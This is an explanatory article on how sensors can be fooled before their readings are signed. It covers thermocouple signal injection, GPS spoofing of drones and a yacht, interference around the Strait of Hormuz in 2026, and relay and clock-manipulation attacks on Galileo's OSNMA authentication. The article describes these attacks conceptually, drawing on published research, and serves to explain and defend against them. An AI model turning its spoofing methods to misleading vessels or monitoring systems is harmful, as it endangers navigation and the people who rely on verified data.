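# Sensor spoofing and signal injection before data is signed

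## What a signature on a sensor reading proves

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, position or sound, into a number that a computer can use. The person who relies on the number was often far from the sensor when it took the reading. For example, a regulator reads a truck's driving record, or a treaty inspector reads measurements of ground motion from another country. To protect such numbers from alteration on the way, engineers have the device add a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anybody can check. But the device signs the number only after a series of physical events has produced it. If a false signal enters during that series, the device signs the false result, and the signature is still valid.

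An attacker can make a sensor produce false readings in two main ways. *Spoofing* means giving the sensor a false signal of the kind it normally receives, such as an imitation satellite signal for a navigation receiver. *Signal injection* means driving the sensor or its electronics with something the sensor was not designed to measure, such as laser light on a microphone. The attacker may be a stranger or the *operator*, the party that owns or runs the equipment. If it is the operator, the victim is the *verifier*, the party that relies on the readings to check what the operator is doing.

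### From the air to a signed record

Suppose a warehouse stores medicine that must stay at or below 20 °C. The air is actually at 30 °C, and a thermometer on the wall sends signed readings to a verifier in another city.

The first stage of the thermometer is the *transducer*, the sensing element that turns the physical quantity into an electrical signal. In this case it is a thermocouple, a junction of two metals. The air warms the junction, and its voltage rises by about 40 microvolts (millionths of a volt) for each degree. That is too little to digitize well, so an amplifier multiplies it by 250, which makes 10 millivolts per degree. A filter smooths away fast fluctuations that cannot be changes in temperature. Then comes the *analog-to-digital converter* (ADC), the circuit that samples a voltage at intervals and turns each sample into a number. At 30 °C it finds 0.3 volts. If it divides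 a range of 3.3 volts into 4,096 steps, it puts out 372, and a small processor turns 372 back into 30 °C. (The figures are illustrative, and they leave out a correction that real thermocouples need for the temperature of the instrument itself.)

The *measurement chain* is the whole path from the air to the stored number. In their 2020 survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Yan, Shin and colleagues count more than 370 known types of sensor and find that they share much of this chain, though some lack a filter and others have several amplifiers.

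The processor, or a security chip beside it, now packs the temperature into a record with a device number, a time and a running count, and signs those bytes. Before the converter there are no bytes to sign, only heat in a piece of metal and a voltage on a wire. Putting all the stages in one chip does not help much. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that sound at the right pitch disturbs motion sensors even when the transducer, converter and processor share one package with a purely digital output.

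### Signatures and attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key, ideally inside a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a chip that signs data without releasing the key. The verifier has the matching public key. To sign a record, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the record changes, and transforms it with the private key. The verifier hashes the record it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

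*Attestation* is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the software it is running. *Trusted Sensors*, a 2011 Microsoft patent application by Saroiu and Wolman, describes the usual procedure. While the machine starts up, each piece of code hashes the next piece before handing over control, and the TPM combines the hashes into a running value. On request, the TPM signs that value, and a verifier can compare it with the value the correct software would produce. In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues used the same key to sign both the software's hash and the sensor reading, so that a verifier can tie a reading to a particular software configuration. However, a check at start-up does not rule out a later break-in. *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing* (Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, 2009) had already raised that problem for devices that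 collect data continuously.

A signature on a reading doesn't prove when the sensor took it. A sequence number inside the record exposes a replay, in which someone resends a genuine reading later. To establish when the sensor took a reading, Saroiu and Wolman suggest that the device get a signed time from its GPS receiver, then take the reading, then get a second GPS time, attaching the next value of a secure counter to each. If the counter values are in order and the two times are less than, say, a minute apart, the sensor must have taken the reading between them. However, the GPS receiver is then a second sensor with its own measurement chain.

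| The verifier checks | A pass shows that | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| the signature, against the device's public key | this device's key signed the record | nobody has extracted the key |
| the record's hash | no bit has changed since signing | the hash function is sound |
| the counter or timestamp | the record is fresh, or dates from a known interval | the counter and the clock are right |
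| the attestation | the device started the expected software | nobody has broken in since |

No row concerns the temperature of the warehouse.

### One false reading, made in two ways

Suppose someone wants the record to show 20 °C while the medicine sits at 30 °C. The simplest way is to hold a cold pack against the thermocouple. The junction cools to 20 °C and its voltage falls by 400 microvolts. The amplifier's output drops from 0.3 to 0.2 volts, and the converter's output drops from 372 to 248. Every stage has worked as designed, and the device signs a reading of 20 °C.

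The second method leaves the junction at 30 °C and disturbs the wiring. An interfering signal that lowers the amplifier's output by a tenth of a volt has the same effect as the cold pack, and if it enters before the amplifier, a shift of 400 microvolts is enough. The converter again outputs 248 and the device again signs 20 °C. The two records differ only in the time and the count. Nobody has stolen the key or touched the software, so both records pass every check in the table. Tu and colleagues used the second method in a 2019 experiment listed by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, attacking temperature sensors with electromagnetic signals from as far as six metres away.

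The two cases differ, even if the record doesn't show it. The cold-pack reading is true of the spot where the sensor sits and false only as a statement about the warehouse. Yan and colleagues make this point about a hairdryer aimed at a thermocouple, and they exclude such cases from their study because the measurement still reflects the temperature near the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen likewise exclude an open flame, and Liu and colleagues exclude a cigarette lighter. Excluding these cases makes sense for people who want to build better sensors, since a better thermometer would report the cold pack's temperature more accurately, but a verifier who cares about the medicine has to consider them too.

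The cold pack is also a very crude form of spoofing. A thermometer normally receives heat, so faking its signal means changing the temperature it measures. With other sensors, an attacker can fake the signal without changing the thing being measured. For example, an imitation satellite signal changes the position that a ship's receiver computes but doesn't move the ship.

### Early work on signed sensors

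Arms control faced this problem long before smartphones did. In 1988, Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* summed up nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. In treaty monitoring, one country reads data from equipment on another's soil, and each presumes that the other will cheat. Simmons's scheme chains together several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. He called this a complete technical solution. But it assumes that a working data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can happen only in the data, by forging, modifying or resending it. The scheme therefore doesn't cover physical interference with what the sensor measures, as with the cold pack.

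Civilian proposals made similar concessions. In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1993) proposed using signatures to detect doctored photographs but conceded that people would always be able to lie with a photograph, through false perspective or a misleading caption. Dua and colleagues built a small sensing device with a TPM, a temperature sensor and a GPS receiver. The device sent signed readings through its owner's mobile device. They claimed that it would capture data from actual events but added that "events could also be faked", which their system did not address.

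A year later, Saroiu and Wolman's *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010) gave signed mobile sensors their usual form. It considers applications whose users have an incentive to lie, for instance about where they are or what their camera saw, and it offers two designs. In the first, a small piece of trusted software, isolated from the phone's ordinary programs, reads the sensor and has the phone's TPM sign the result. This needs no hardware beyond the TPM. The second builds the signing function into each sensor, which costs more but means a verifier no longer has to trust the phone's software. The second design moves the signature closer to the converter, but signing still happens after conversion.

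The two researchers were soon among the first to warn that signing is not enough. In their 2012 paper with Liu, they observed that some GPS devices have a simulated mode that outputs made-up locations, and a system that signs all output will sign these too. Liu and colleagues therefore signed the sensor's settings along with the reading, so that a verifier can see that simulation was on. This fully solves the problem of false readings caused by a setting, but it can't detect physical interference, such as a cold pack placed against a temperature sensor, because the settings stay the same.

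Meanwhile, other researchers had been attacking the sensors themselves. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen credit Fu and Xu with the term *transduction attack* for an attack that exploits the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. By 2018 it was clear that a secure processor that accepts whatever its sensor delivers will sign false data as readily as true data. The remedy is to keep checking the sensor's output against something else, because a stronger key does not help detect false data.

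### Can anyone authenticate the conversion?

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that converting a physical quantity into an analog signal is "a process that fundamentally cannot be authenticated". To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret to mark it in a way that nobody else can. Warm air and the current in a wire carry no such mark. A transducer responds to anything that has the right effect on it and produces the same voltage whatever the cause, so the circuit at the other end of the wire cannot check what caused the signal.

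How far this holds depends on whether the sensor is *passive* or *active*. A passive sensor, such as a thermometer or a microphone, measures a stimulus that already exists around it. An active sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, sends out a stimulus and measures what comes back.

For passive sensors, the argument holds except for the wiring. Zhang and Rasmussen, whose method the survey describes, switch the sensor on and off in a secret pattern, so any voltage that appears while the sensor is off must have come from somewhere else. An attacker who has to guess *n* secret bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a million for 20 bits. This provides evidence about the connection between sensor and converter, which is in tension with the survey's broader statement that there is no way to authenticate the analog part of that connection. The method would not detect the cold pack, because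 the cold pack's effect comes and goes with the switch exactly as the effect of real cold air would.

Satellite navigation receivers are unusual among passive sensors because they receive a message, which the transmitter can sign. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave GPS attacks out of their survey for roughly this reason, since the receiver is an intentional communication interface and not a hardware flaw. Even a signed satellite signal shows only who sent it, so someone can still relay the genuine signal to another place as it arrives.

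Active sensors are in a better position because they emit their own stimulus. The sensor can vary or withhold its pulses unpredictably and check that the echo changes accordingly, a technique called physical challenge-response. A match is good evidence that the echo came from the sensor's own pulse, but it doesn't show what the pulse hit, so a cardboard wall put up to deceive the sensor would pass. "Fundamentally" therefore seems right for the step from the world to the transducer, but too strong for some of the later steps.

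### Intended and unintended responses

Unlike the cold pack, signal injection requires a flaw in the thermometer. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), another survey, classifies such flaws by first defining each component's intended response as *y = f(x)*, where *x* is the input it should handle. For the thermocouple, *x* is heat and *y* is a voltage. Real components also respond in unintended ways, which fall into two groups.

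An *out-of-range response*, written *f′(x)*, occurs when the input is of the right physical kind but too strong or too fast. If it is too strong, the output simply sticks at its maximum. Inputs that are too fast cause subtler trouble. An amplifier's output is never exactly proportional to its input, and a better description is

*f′(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …*

A fast oscillation of amplitude *A* averages to zero, but its square is never negative, so the squared term adds a steady offset of *a₂A²/2*. In a thermometer, this offset appears as a change in temperature, downward if *a₂* is negative.

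The converter has its own weakness, *aliasing*. A converter that takes ω_s samples a second cannot represent frequencies above half that rate. A faster signal of frequency ω appears in the data at the frequency |ω − kω_s|, where *k* is the whole number nearest to ω/ω_s. With 100 samples a second, a disturbance at 1,001 cycles per second looks like a slow wave of one cycle per second, and a disturbance at exactly 1,000 looks like a constant.

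The other group is *cross-field responses*, written *g*, in which energy of the wrong physical kind gets in or out. An outside influence *z*, such as a radio wave, adds an unwanted *g₂(z)* to the output, typically because a wire acts as an antenna. In the reverse case, *g₁(x)*, the circuit radiates traces of its internal signals, which helps eavesdroppers more than forgers. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds, from acoustic to electrical, and treat an injection as a chain of conversions between kinds that must end in an electrical signal. They found no published attack that used heat as the unwanted influence, because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to take effect.

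The disturbed wiring in the warehouse combines both groups. The wire picks up the radio signal, a cross-field response, and the amplifier's squared term turns that signal into a steady offset, an out-of-range response. The attack works because no stage checks its input from the previous stage, which Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust". They conclude that a defender may have to block only one step, because an attack needs all of its steps to work.

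In this notation the cold pack is a different *x*, and the thermometer's output is *f(x)*, the intended response. Xiao and colleagues exclude spoofing of LiDAR, the laser rangefinders on many self-driving cars, for the same reason, since the false light is of the kind the sensor is designed to detect. (They use "spoofing" for any attack that yields a plausible wrong reading.) Even if a manufacturer removed *f′* and *g* entirely, the thermometer would still sign a false reading of 20 °C.

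### The outsider and the operator

Almost all of this research is about one kind of attacker, called the *outsider* here. In their survey, Xiao and colleagues summarize the common assumptions: the outsider cannot touch the victim's sensor, may have practised on an identical one, and often has to guess from outward signs, such as an indicator light, whether the attack is working. The outsider's main difficulty is distance. Xiao and colleagues find that radio attacks usually work only at short range and often need equipment that is expensive and hard to carry, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that many published attacks reached no further than a few centimetres. Shielding and filters make attacks even harder. The outsider also has to avoid notice, because the sensor's owner wants correct readings and will investigate strange ones.

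Falsifying a reading is easier for the sensor's operator than for an outside attacker. The operator has physical access to the sensor, plenty of time to experiment and nobody on site to raise an alarm, and may even have altered the sensor before installing it. Range, cost and portability, which Xiao and colleagues use to grade how practical an attack is, hardly matter. More seriously, the standard models exclude attackers who change the measured quantity itself. That is reasonable for an outsider transmitting from a distance, but an operator can heat or cool the air around a thermometer.

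A signature is still worth having against an operator because it prevents the easiest fraud, typing in a different number. Dua, Bulusu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* that fraud is much less likely when it requires tampering with the physical world and not merely with software. They list "physical data poisoning" among the threats they do not address. This is their term for changing the phenomenon itself, as when drivers agree to go slowly so that a traffic app shows congestion.

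That seems right for thousands of phone owners with little at stake, but doubtful for one operator with one thermometer and a warehouse of spoiling medicine. The same article mentions an attack that extracted the private key from an obsolete TPM, which took specialist skills, about six months and some $200,000 worth of equipment. A cold pack to chill the thermometer costs a few dollars.

Arms control inspectors have always had to plan for an operator who may cheat, and their use of the word "authentication" reflects this. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) gives the word two meanings. The first is assurance that data came from the specified equipment, in the right time window, and that nobody altered it afterwards. A signature can provide most of that assurance. The second is confidence that the equipment accurately reports the state of what it monitors, which no signature can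 provide.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty combines signatures with physical security and comparisons between stations. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), its stations sign their data, and the data centre does not use records with failed signatures to detect events. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, whose status the station reports to the data centre. Analysts also watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with the rest of the network. An underground explosion shakes stations in many countries, so a host who faked the ground motion at one station would have to match what all the others recorded. A warehouse with one thermometer has no other readings to compare, and an operator who holds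 the key to the building can get to the sensor.

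## False satellite signals and the positions of ships and drones

Ships, trucks, drones and phones calculate their positions from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. The signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones follow a public format that anyone with suitable equipment can imitate.

*On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario in which a cargo truck carries a tamper-proof GPS unit that sends cryptographically authenticated position reports to a monitoring centre. A thief transmits false GPS signals near the truck and drives it away. The centre continues to receive authentic reports, but the positions in them are false.

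### How a receiver turns delays into a position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a fixed pattern of pulses, called the *spreading code*, and a *navigation message*, which gives the satellite's orbit, its clock corrections and the time of transmission. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal, which gives the arrival time. It then multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A Galileo signal from directly overhead takes about 77 milliseconds to travel some 23,000 km.

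Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver whose clock is wrong by one microsecond gets every distance wrong by 300 metres. Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks that drift by far more than that. What they measure is therefore a *pseudorange*, the true distance plus an error that is the same for every satellite:

*Rᵢ = dᵢ + c·δ*

Here *Rᵢ* is the pseudorange to satellite *i*, *dᵢ* is the true distance, *c* is the speed of light and *δ* is the error of the receiver's clock. There are four unknowns, three coordinates and *δ*, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. By solving the four equations it obtains both its position and the exact time. (Real receivers also correct for the atmosphere and for errors in the satellites' own clocks.)

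The same sums are easier to follow on a straight road with a transmitter at each end. If the road has length *D* and the receiver stands at distance *x* from the first transmitter, the pseudoranges are *R₁ = x + cδ* and *R₂ = D − x + cδ*. Subtracting one from the other removes the clock error and leaves *x = (R₁ − R₂ + D)/2*. Adding them gives *cδ = (R₁ + R₂ − D)/2*. Now suppose an attacker makes one or both signals arrive a microsecond late:

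| Signal that arrives 1 µs late | Computed position | Computed time |
|---|---|---|
| the first | moves 150 m away from the first transmitter | 0.5 µs late |
| the second | moves 150 m towards the first transmitter | 0.5 µs late |
| both | stays the same | 1 µs late |

The same is true of satellites in three dimensions. Delaying one signal shifts the receiver's calculated position in a direction that depends on where that satellite is in the sky, while delaying all of them equally changes only its calculated time. Most of the attacks and defences described below depend on this difference.

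### Takeover and jamming

*Jamming* drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver stops producing a position and its user normally notices. Spoofing is harder because the receiver must keep producing positions while the attacker changes them.

A spoofer has to take over a receiver that is already following the real signals. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) explain in *Drone Hack* how their laboratory at the University of Texas did this. Their device first receives the real signals so that it can predict them. It then transmits imitations that line up with the real signals at the victim's antenna to within a few metres, at a strength too low to have any effect. Next it raises the power until the imitations are slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver now follows the imitations, but its computed position does not change because they still agree with the real signals.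 Finally, the device gradually shifts the timing of the imitations, and the computed position moves with them.

Tippenhauer and colleagues measured how closely false signals must align with real ones. They mixed the two in a cable to prevent outside disturbance and fed the mixture to a commercial receiver. The false signals needed only slightly more power than the real ones, a difference too small for a power monitor to catch in practice. Timing mattered more. When the false signals were off by the equivalent of more than about 20 metres, the receiver tended to lose its lock on the satellites, which an alert user might notice. These figures come from one model of receiver, and the researchers decline to generalize from them.

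A simpler attack skips aligning the false signals with the real ones, but causes a visible interruption. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than a hundred academic researchers worldwide could build a precise spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work. They added that an off-the-shelf signal simulator would be enough to confuse a drone. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues estimated that equipment for a basic attack costs less than $100.

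### One transmitter and many receivers

If all the imitation signals come from one antenna, a receiver 30 metres farther from it gets every signal a tenth of a microsecond later. As the last row of the table shows, an equal delay changes the receiver's clock but does not change the computed position. Every receiver in range therefore computes the same position, however far apart they are, and their clocks differ by only a few nanoseconds for each metre between them. Tippenhauer and colleagues prove this for any number of receivers.

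Falsifying the positions of a group of receivers while keeping the distances between them right is much harder. The attacker needs several antennas, each imitating one satellite and placed so that its signal reaches all the receivers with the right differences in delay. With two receivers, each antenna can be anywhere on a certain curved surface. A third receiver limits the possible locations to a curve, a fourth to at most two points, and a fifth to at most one.

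This suggests a cheap defence, which is to mount two ordinary receivers a known distance apart, for instance at either end of a ship's deck, and sound an alarm if they report the same position. The satellites, signals and receivers don't have to change. The distance must exceed the normal error of a few metres, which is easy on a cargo ship but hard on a small drone. The defence also assumes that the attacker's signals reach both antennas together. An attacker close enough to feed each antenna separately, such as the vehicle's own operator, can give each receiver a different false position.

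### The Texas drone and yacht tests

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the Texas team tested its device on a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The aircraft was an unmodified Hornet Mini, about a metre and a half long, of a type that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin while the transmitter stood on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

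The false signals captured the receiver at once. The team then imitated an upward movement. The autopilot, which was set to hold a constant height, responded to the apparent climb by descending, and a safety pilot had to step in to keep the aircraft from drifting out of control. The Hornet Mini used an altimeter for its height instead of GPS, but its software predicted the next height using the vertical speed from GPS, so the false signals could still force the aircraft down. A second sensor therefore doesn't help much if the software still uses data from the spoofed one. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) mentions more recent attacks that shift the position slowly enough to escape detection even when the receiver is closely combined with motion sensors.

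Shepard and colleagues demonstrated control of a drone only for short periods. They write that making a drone crash is easy but steering it is difficult, because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react.

UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* describes a June 2013 test aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht worth $80 million, whose owners let a research team join a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes. In international waters about 30 miles off Italy, two graduate students stood on the upper deck with a briefcase-sized box and aimed faint imitation signals at the ship's two GPS antennas, gradually overpowering the real ones.

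No alarm sounded. The team then moved the false position slightly to one side of the planned course. The crew saw the deviation on the chart and steered back, which took the real ship off course in the opposite direction. After several such corrections, the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the one on the chart. The people aboard felt the ship turn and could see its curved wake, but the chart display showed a straight line.

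The transmitter was on board, at most a ship's length from the antennas, so the test does not show how far away such an attack would work. It is good evidence, though, that the bridge equipment did not compare its inputs. If a single transmitting antenna captured both of the yacht's receivers, they must have computed the same position. Comparing the two positions, as Tippenhauer and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, could then have exposed the attack if the receivers' antennas were far enough apart.

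### Interference around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Interference with satellite navigation was already common in the Persian Gulf, and it increased within days. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* reports 1,735 interference events affecting 655 cargo ships in the first days of the war. Most lasted three to four hours. The number of events per day rose from 350 on the first day to 672 on 2 March.

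Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, from a company that sells ship tracking, gives a far larger figure of about 978,000 events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Gulf. That is more than 10,000 a day, so the two firms can't be counting the same thing, and the number of ships is a better guide than the number of events. Windward counted more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* gives that as the figure for a single day, while Windward's own page gives it for the first two weeks in one place and for the whole quarter in another.

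Ships appeared to be at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. Many that were lying still seemed to sail in large circles. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas tests, told *Scientific American* that he suspects the circles are a default setting in cheap commercial spoofers (*Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*). On 10 March a new pattern appeared off the United Arab Emirates. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait, and that the tracking service MarineTraffic found these tracks inconsistent with the ships' reported headings.

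None of the published counts show how much of this interference was spoofing and how much was jamming. Windward uses "jamming" for both blocked signals and injected false positions, and Lloyd's List counts interference of every kind. Noise can deprive a receiver of its position, but it can't produce the steady circles around airports seen in the tracks, so a good part of the interference must have been spoofing. MarineTraffic associates ships clustered at a single point with jamming, but Tippenhauer and colleagues' geometry predicts the same pattern when many receivers are within range of one spoofing antenna. Plain jamming also happened. The head of Fugro, a Dutch company that surveys the seabed, said in MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) that its vessels sometimes could not work because they had no navigation at all.

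The experts also disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" the Iranians were doing the spoofing. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source of the new hotspots was neighbouring countries trying to divert Iranian drones. Both may be right about different transmitters. Humphreys's own Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that interference probably came from both sides.

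Large vessels carry an *automatic identification system* (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course so that others can avoid it. The beacon takes its position from the GPS receiver, so if that position is false, the ship broadcasts it to others. According to Humphreys, an experienced crew soon notices that its own position is absurd and falls back on radar and binoculars, but it still sees false positions for all the other ships, in a strait that narrows to 21 miles and that 130 to 150 vessels normally cross each day. Windward also describes ships whose false positions made them appear to call at Iranian ports, which set off sanctions alerts at banks and insurers. Signing each AIS message would not have prevented this, because the messages did come from those ships and reported what their receivers had computed.

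Old equipment makes the problem worse. Many ships' receivers use only the original civilian GPS signal, and Humphreys estimates that they are about 15 years out of date. A recent phone compares signals from several satellite systems on two or three frequencies. But if a captain navigates by iPad and has a collision, the insurer may refuse to pay because the device wasn't approved.

On 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues official security advice to merchant ships in the region, reported that interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Gulf. Five days later, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. According to JMIC's figures, only a few dozen ships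 a day were then passing through the strait, so most of the affected ships must have been at anchor or working elsewhere in the region. Fugro has fitted several vessels with antennas and software that filter out jamming signals, and says they are already helping.

### Galileo's signed navigation messages

Ships could be better protected if the satellites signed their signals. Galileo is the first system to do this for civilians. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) has been in operation since 24 July 2025. It has to work by one-way broadcast to an unlimited number of receivers, none of which can be trusted with a secret, and there is room for only a few extra bits. A full digital signature on every message would take up too much of that room. OSNMA therefore uses short authentication tags and releases the key to each tag only after the tag has gone out. Wang, Zhang and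 colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Galileo's operators prepare a long chain of keys in reverse. They begin with a random secret key and hash it over and over, so that each key is the hash of the one that comes after it in use: *Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)*. Anyone who has a later key can compute the earlier ones, but nobody can work forwards.
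2. They sign the last key they computed, the root key *K₀*, with an ordinary digital signature. Receivers check it with a public key that they obtain from the European GNSS Service Centre.
3. A satellite sends its navigation data in a block lasting 30 seconds. In the next block it sends a 40-bit tag, which it has computed from those data, the satellite's number and the time, using a key that is still secret.
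4. One block later, it releases the key.
5. The receiver hashes the released key repeatedly until it arrives at the root key, which shows that the key is genuine. Then it computes the tag for itself and compares it with the one it received.

Before the key is public, a forger can only guess the tag, and a guess has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of being right, or about one in a trillion. Once the key is public, anyone can make valid tags for that moment in the past. So the receiver must also get the time independently, from an internal clock or a time server, and reject signals whose stated time differs from it by more than a set tolerance, typically 30 seconds.

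OSNMA authenticates the content of the navigation message (orbits, clock corrections and time) but not the signal's arrival time. A receiver needs both to calculate its position, and it measures the arrival time from the spreading code, which is still public. At the launch, the EU's space agency (EUSPA) said in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that the service does not prevent spoofing or jamming, though it makes spoofing considerably harder.

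When satellite signals are unsigned, an attacker facing several receivers can invent satellite positions that suit a nearby transmitter. If the attacker must use the genuine orbits and the target has five or more receivers in a fixed formation, then by Tippenhauer and colleagues' geometry each transmitting antenna has at most one possible position, about as far away as the satellite itself. Measurement error gives the attacker some leeway, but combining authenticated orbits with several receivers is a stronger defence than either alone.

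Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, is so far used mostly in professional equipment. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists timing receivers for critical infrastructure, Romanian patrol vessels and the digital recorders that new EU trucks and buses have had to carry since December 2025. As of 2025, the vast majority of GNSS receivers did not support any authentication, according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*.

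### Relaying a genuine signal

A relay defeats OSNMA without any forgery. Suppose a ship is at sea and an attacker has an antenna in a port 3 km away. The antenna picks up the genuine signals of all the satellites in view, and a transmitter in the port sends the mixture on towards the ship, strongly enough to drown out the direct signals. The pseudoranges that the ship's receiver measures are

*Rᵢ = dᵢ(port) + c·(δ + Δ)*

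where *dᵢ(port)* is the distance from satellite *i* to the antenna in the port and *Δ* is the extra delay. The 3 km to the ship take 10 microseconds. If the electronics add another 5, then *Δ* is 15 microseconds, which would be 4.5 km in distance. But it is the same for every satellite, so the equations attribute all of it to the clock. The receiver computes the position of the antenna in the port, exactly, and a time that is 15 microseconds late. Every tag is correct because the satellites made it, and the receiver's time check allows an error two million times larger.

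This simple relay can only make a ship appear to be where the attacker's antenna is. *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023) assumes that an attacker can do no more than this to authenticated signals, and therefore that all the authenticated ranges change by the same amount. Motallebighomi and colleagues showed that this assumption is too optimistic when the spreading codes are public. Their equipment receives the genuine signals near the victim, uses the codes to separate them by satellite, and retransmits each signal with its own delay. Delays alone can move the calculated position in any direction, as the first two rows of the table show, because delaying the other signals longer makes one satellite look closer.

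The equipment passes on each bit of the navigation message as it arrives, so the false signals lag by less than 24 milliseconds. The researchers moved a receiver's computed position by almost 4,000 km and made a stationary receiver appear to follow a 2.4 km path around a reservoir. The receivers in their tests did not check signatures, which few receivers could do in 2022, and the researchers assumed that the victim had no other means of detecting spoofing. However, a signature check would probably not have detected the attack, because the attack does not change the content of the messages.

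### Attacks on the receiver's clock

Wang and colleagues did test receivers that check OSNMA, using a different attack that targets the receiver's clock. A receiver that gets the time from an unprotected internet server, or from the computer it is plugged into, will accept a wrong time from that source. An attacker who sets the clock back to match an old signal makes that signal look current, because the check only establishes that the two times agree, and both can be wrong.

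The simplest attack replays recorded satellite signals. When researchers left its clock alone, a commercial Septentrio receiver rejected signals more than 30 seconds old. After they altered the time it received over the network, it accepted a recording 150 seconds old and reported the position as authenticated. A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old.

A replay can only make a receiver report the place where the signals were recorded. The second version removes that limit. Because the keys for past times are public, the researchers could write false navigation messages for any location and attach valid tags. They made the u-blox receiver report four chosen positions in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, with computed heights within ten metres of the intended ones. A third version forged signals on two frequencies at once so that they would agree if a receiver compared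 them, but the researchers tested it only on software receivers, not commercial ones.

The attack has three limits. In the laboratory it worked reliably at up to four metres, although stronger equipment would extend that range. The attacker needs access to the receiver's time source as well as its antenna. A forged position also always comes with a time in the past. A monitoring centre that receives position reports as they are made would immediately notice a report dated two days earlier, but might well overlook a lag of two and a half minutes. Someone reading stored records a month later couldn't detect either delay unless the records also included a time from another source.

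The researchers informed both manufacturers and Galileo's help desk. They mostly propose ordinary security measures: getting the time over an authenticated connection, protecting the commands that set the clock, and refusing large backward jumps in time. If a receiver relies on an internal clock that drifts by *e* seconds a day and the tolerance is *B* seconds, it can run for about *B/e* days before the clock needs correcting, which is 30 days for a drift of one second a day and a tolerance of 30 seconds. A smaller tolerance leaves the attacker less room but requires more frequent corrections. The researchers also suggest that Galileo give satellites over different regions different keys, so that a key released in one region would be useless for forging a position in another.

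The attack is consistent with what Galileo's operators promised, because OSNMA's rules already require a receiver to have the correct time. It makes the receiver's time wrong without breaking the cryptography.

### Authenticating the ranging signal

Galileo's next step is to protect the arrival time as well. The Signal Authentication Service (SAS) encrypts the spreading code on one of Galileo's signals, so that nobody without the key can generate it in advance. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the European Commission and Septentrio, explains how a receiver can use a code that it doesn't know. The receiver first downloads short pieces of the code, up to 16 milliseconds long, which Galileo has encrypted with OSNMA keys that are not yet public. It then records the raw radio signal when one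 of these pieces is due. When the satellites release the key, at least ten seconds later, the receiver decrypts the piece and looks for it in the recording. If it is there, the recording contains the genuine signal, and the position of the match gives the arrival time.

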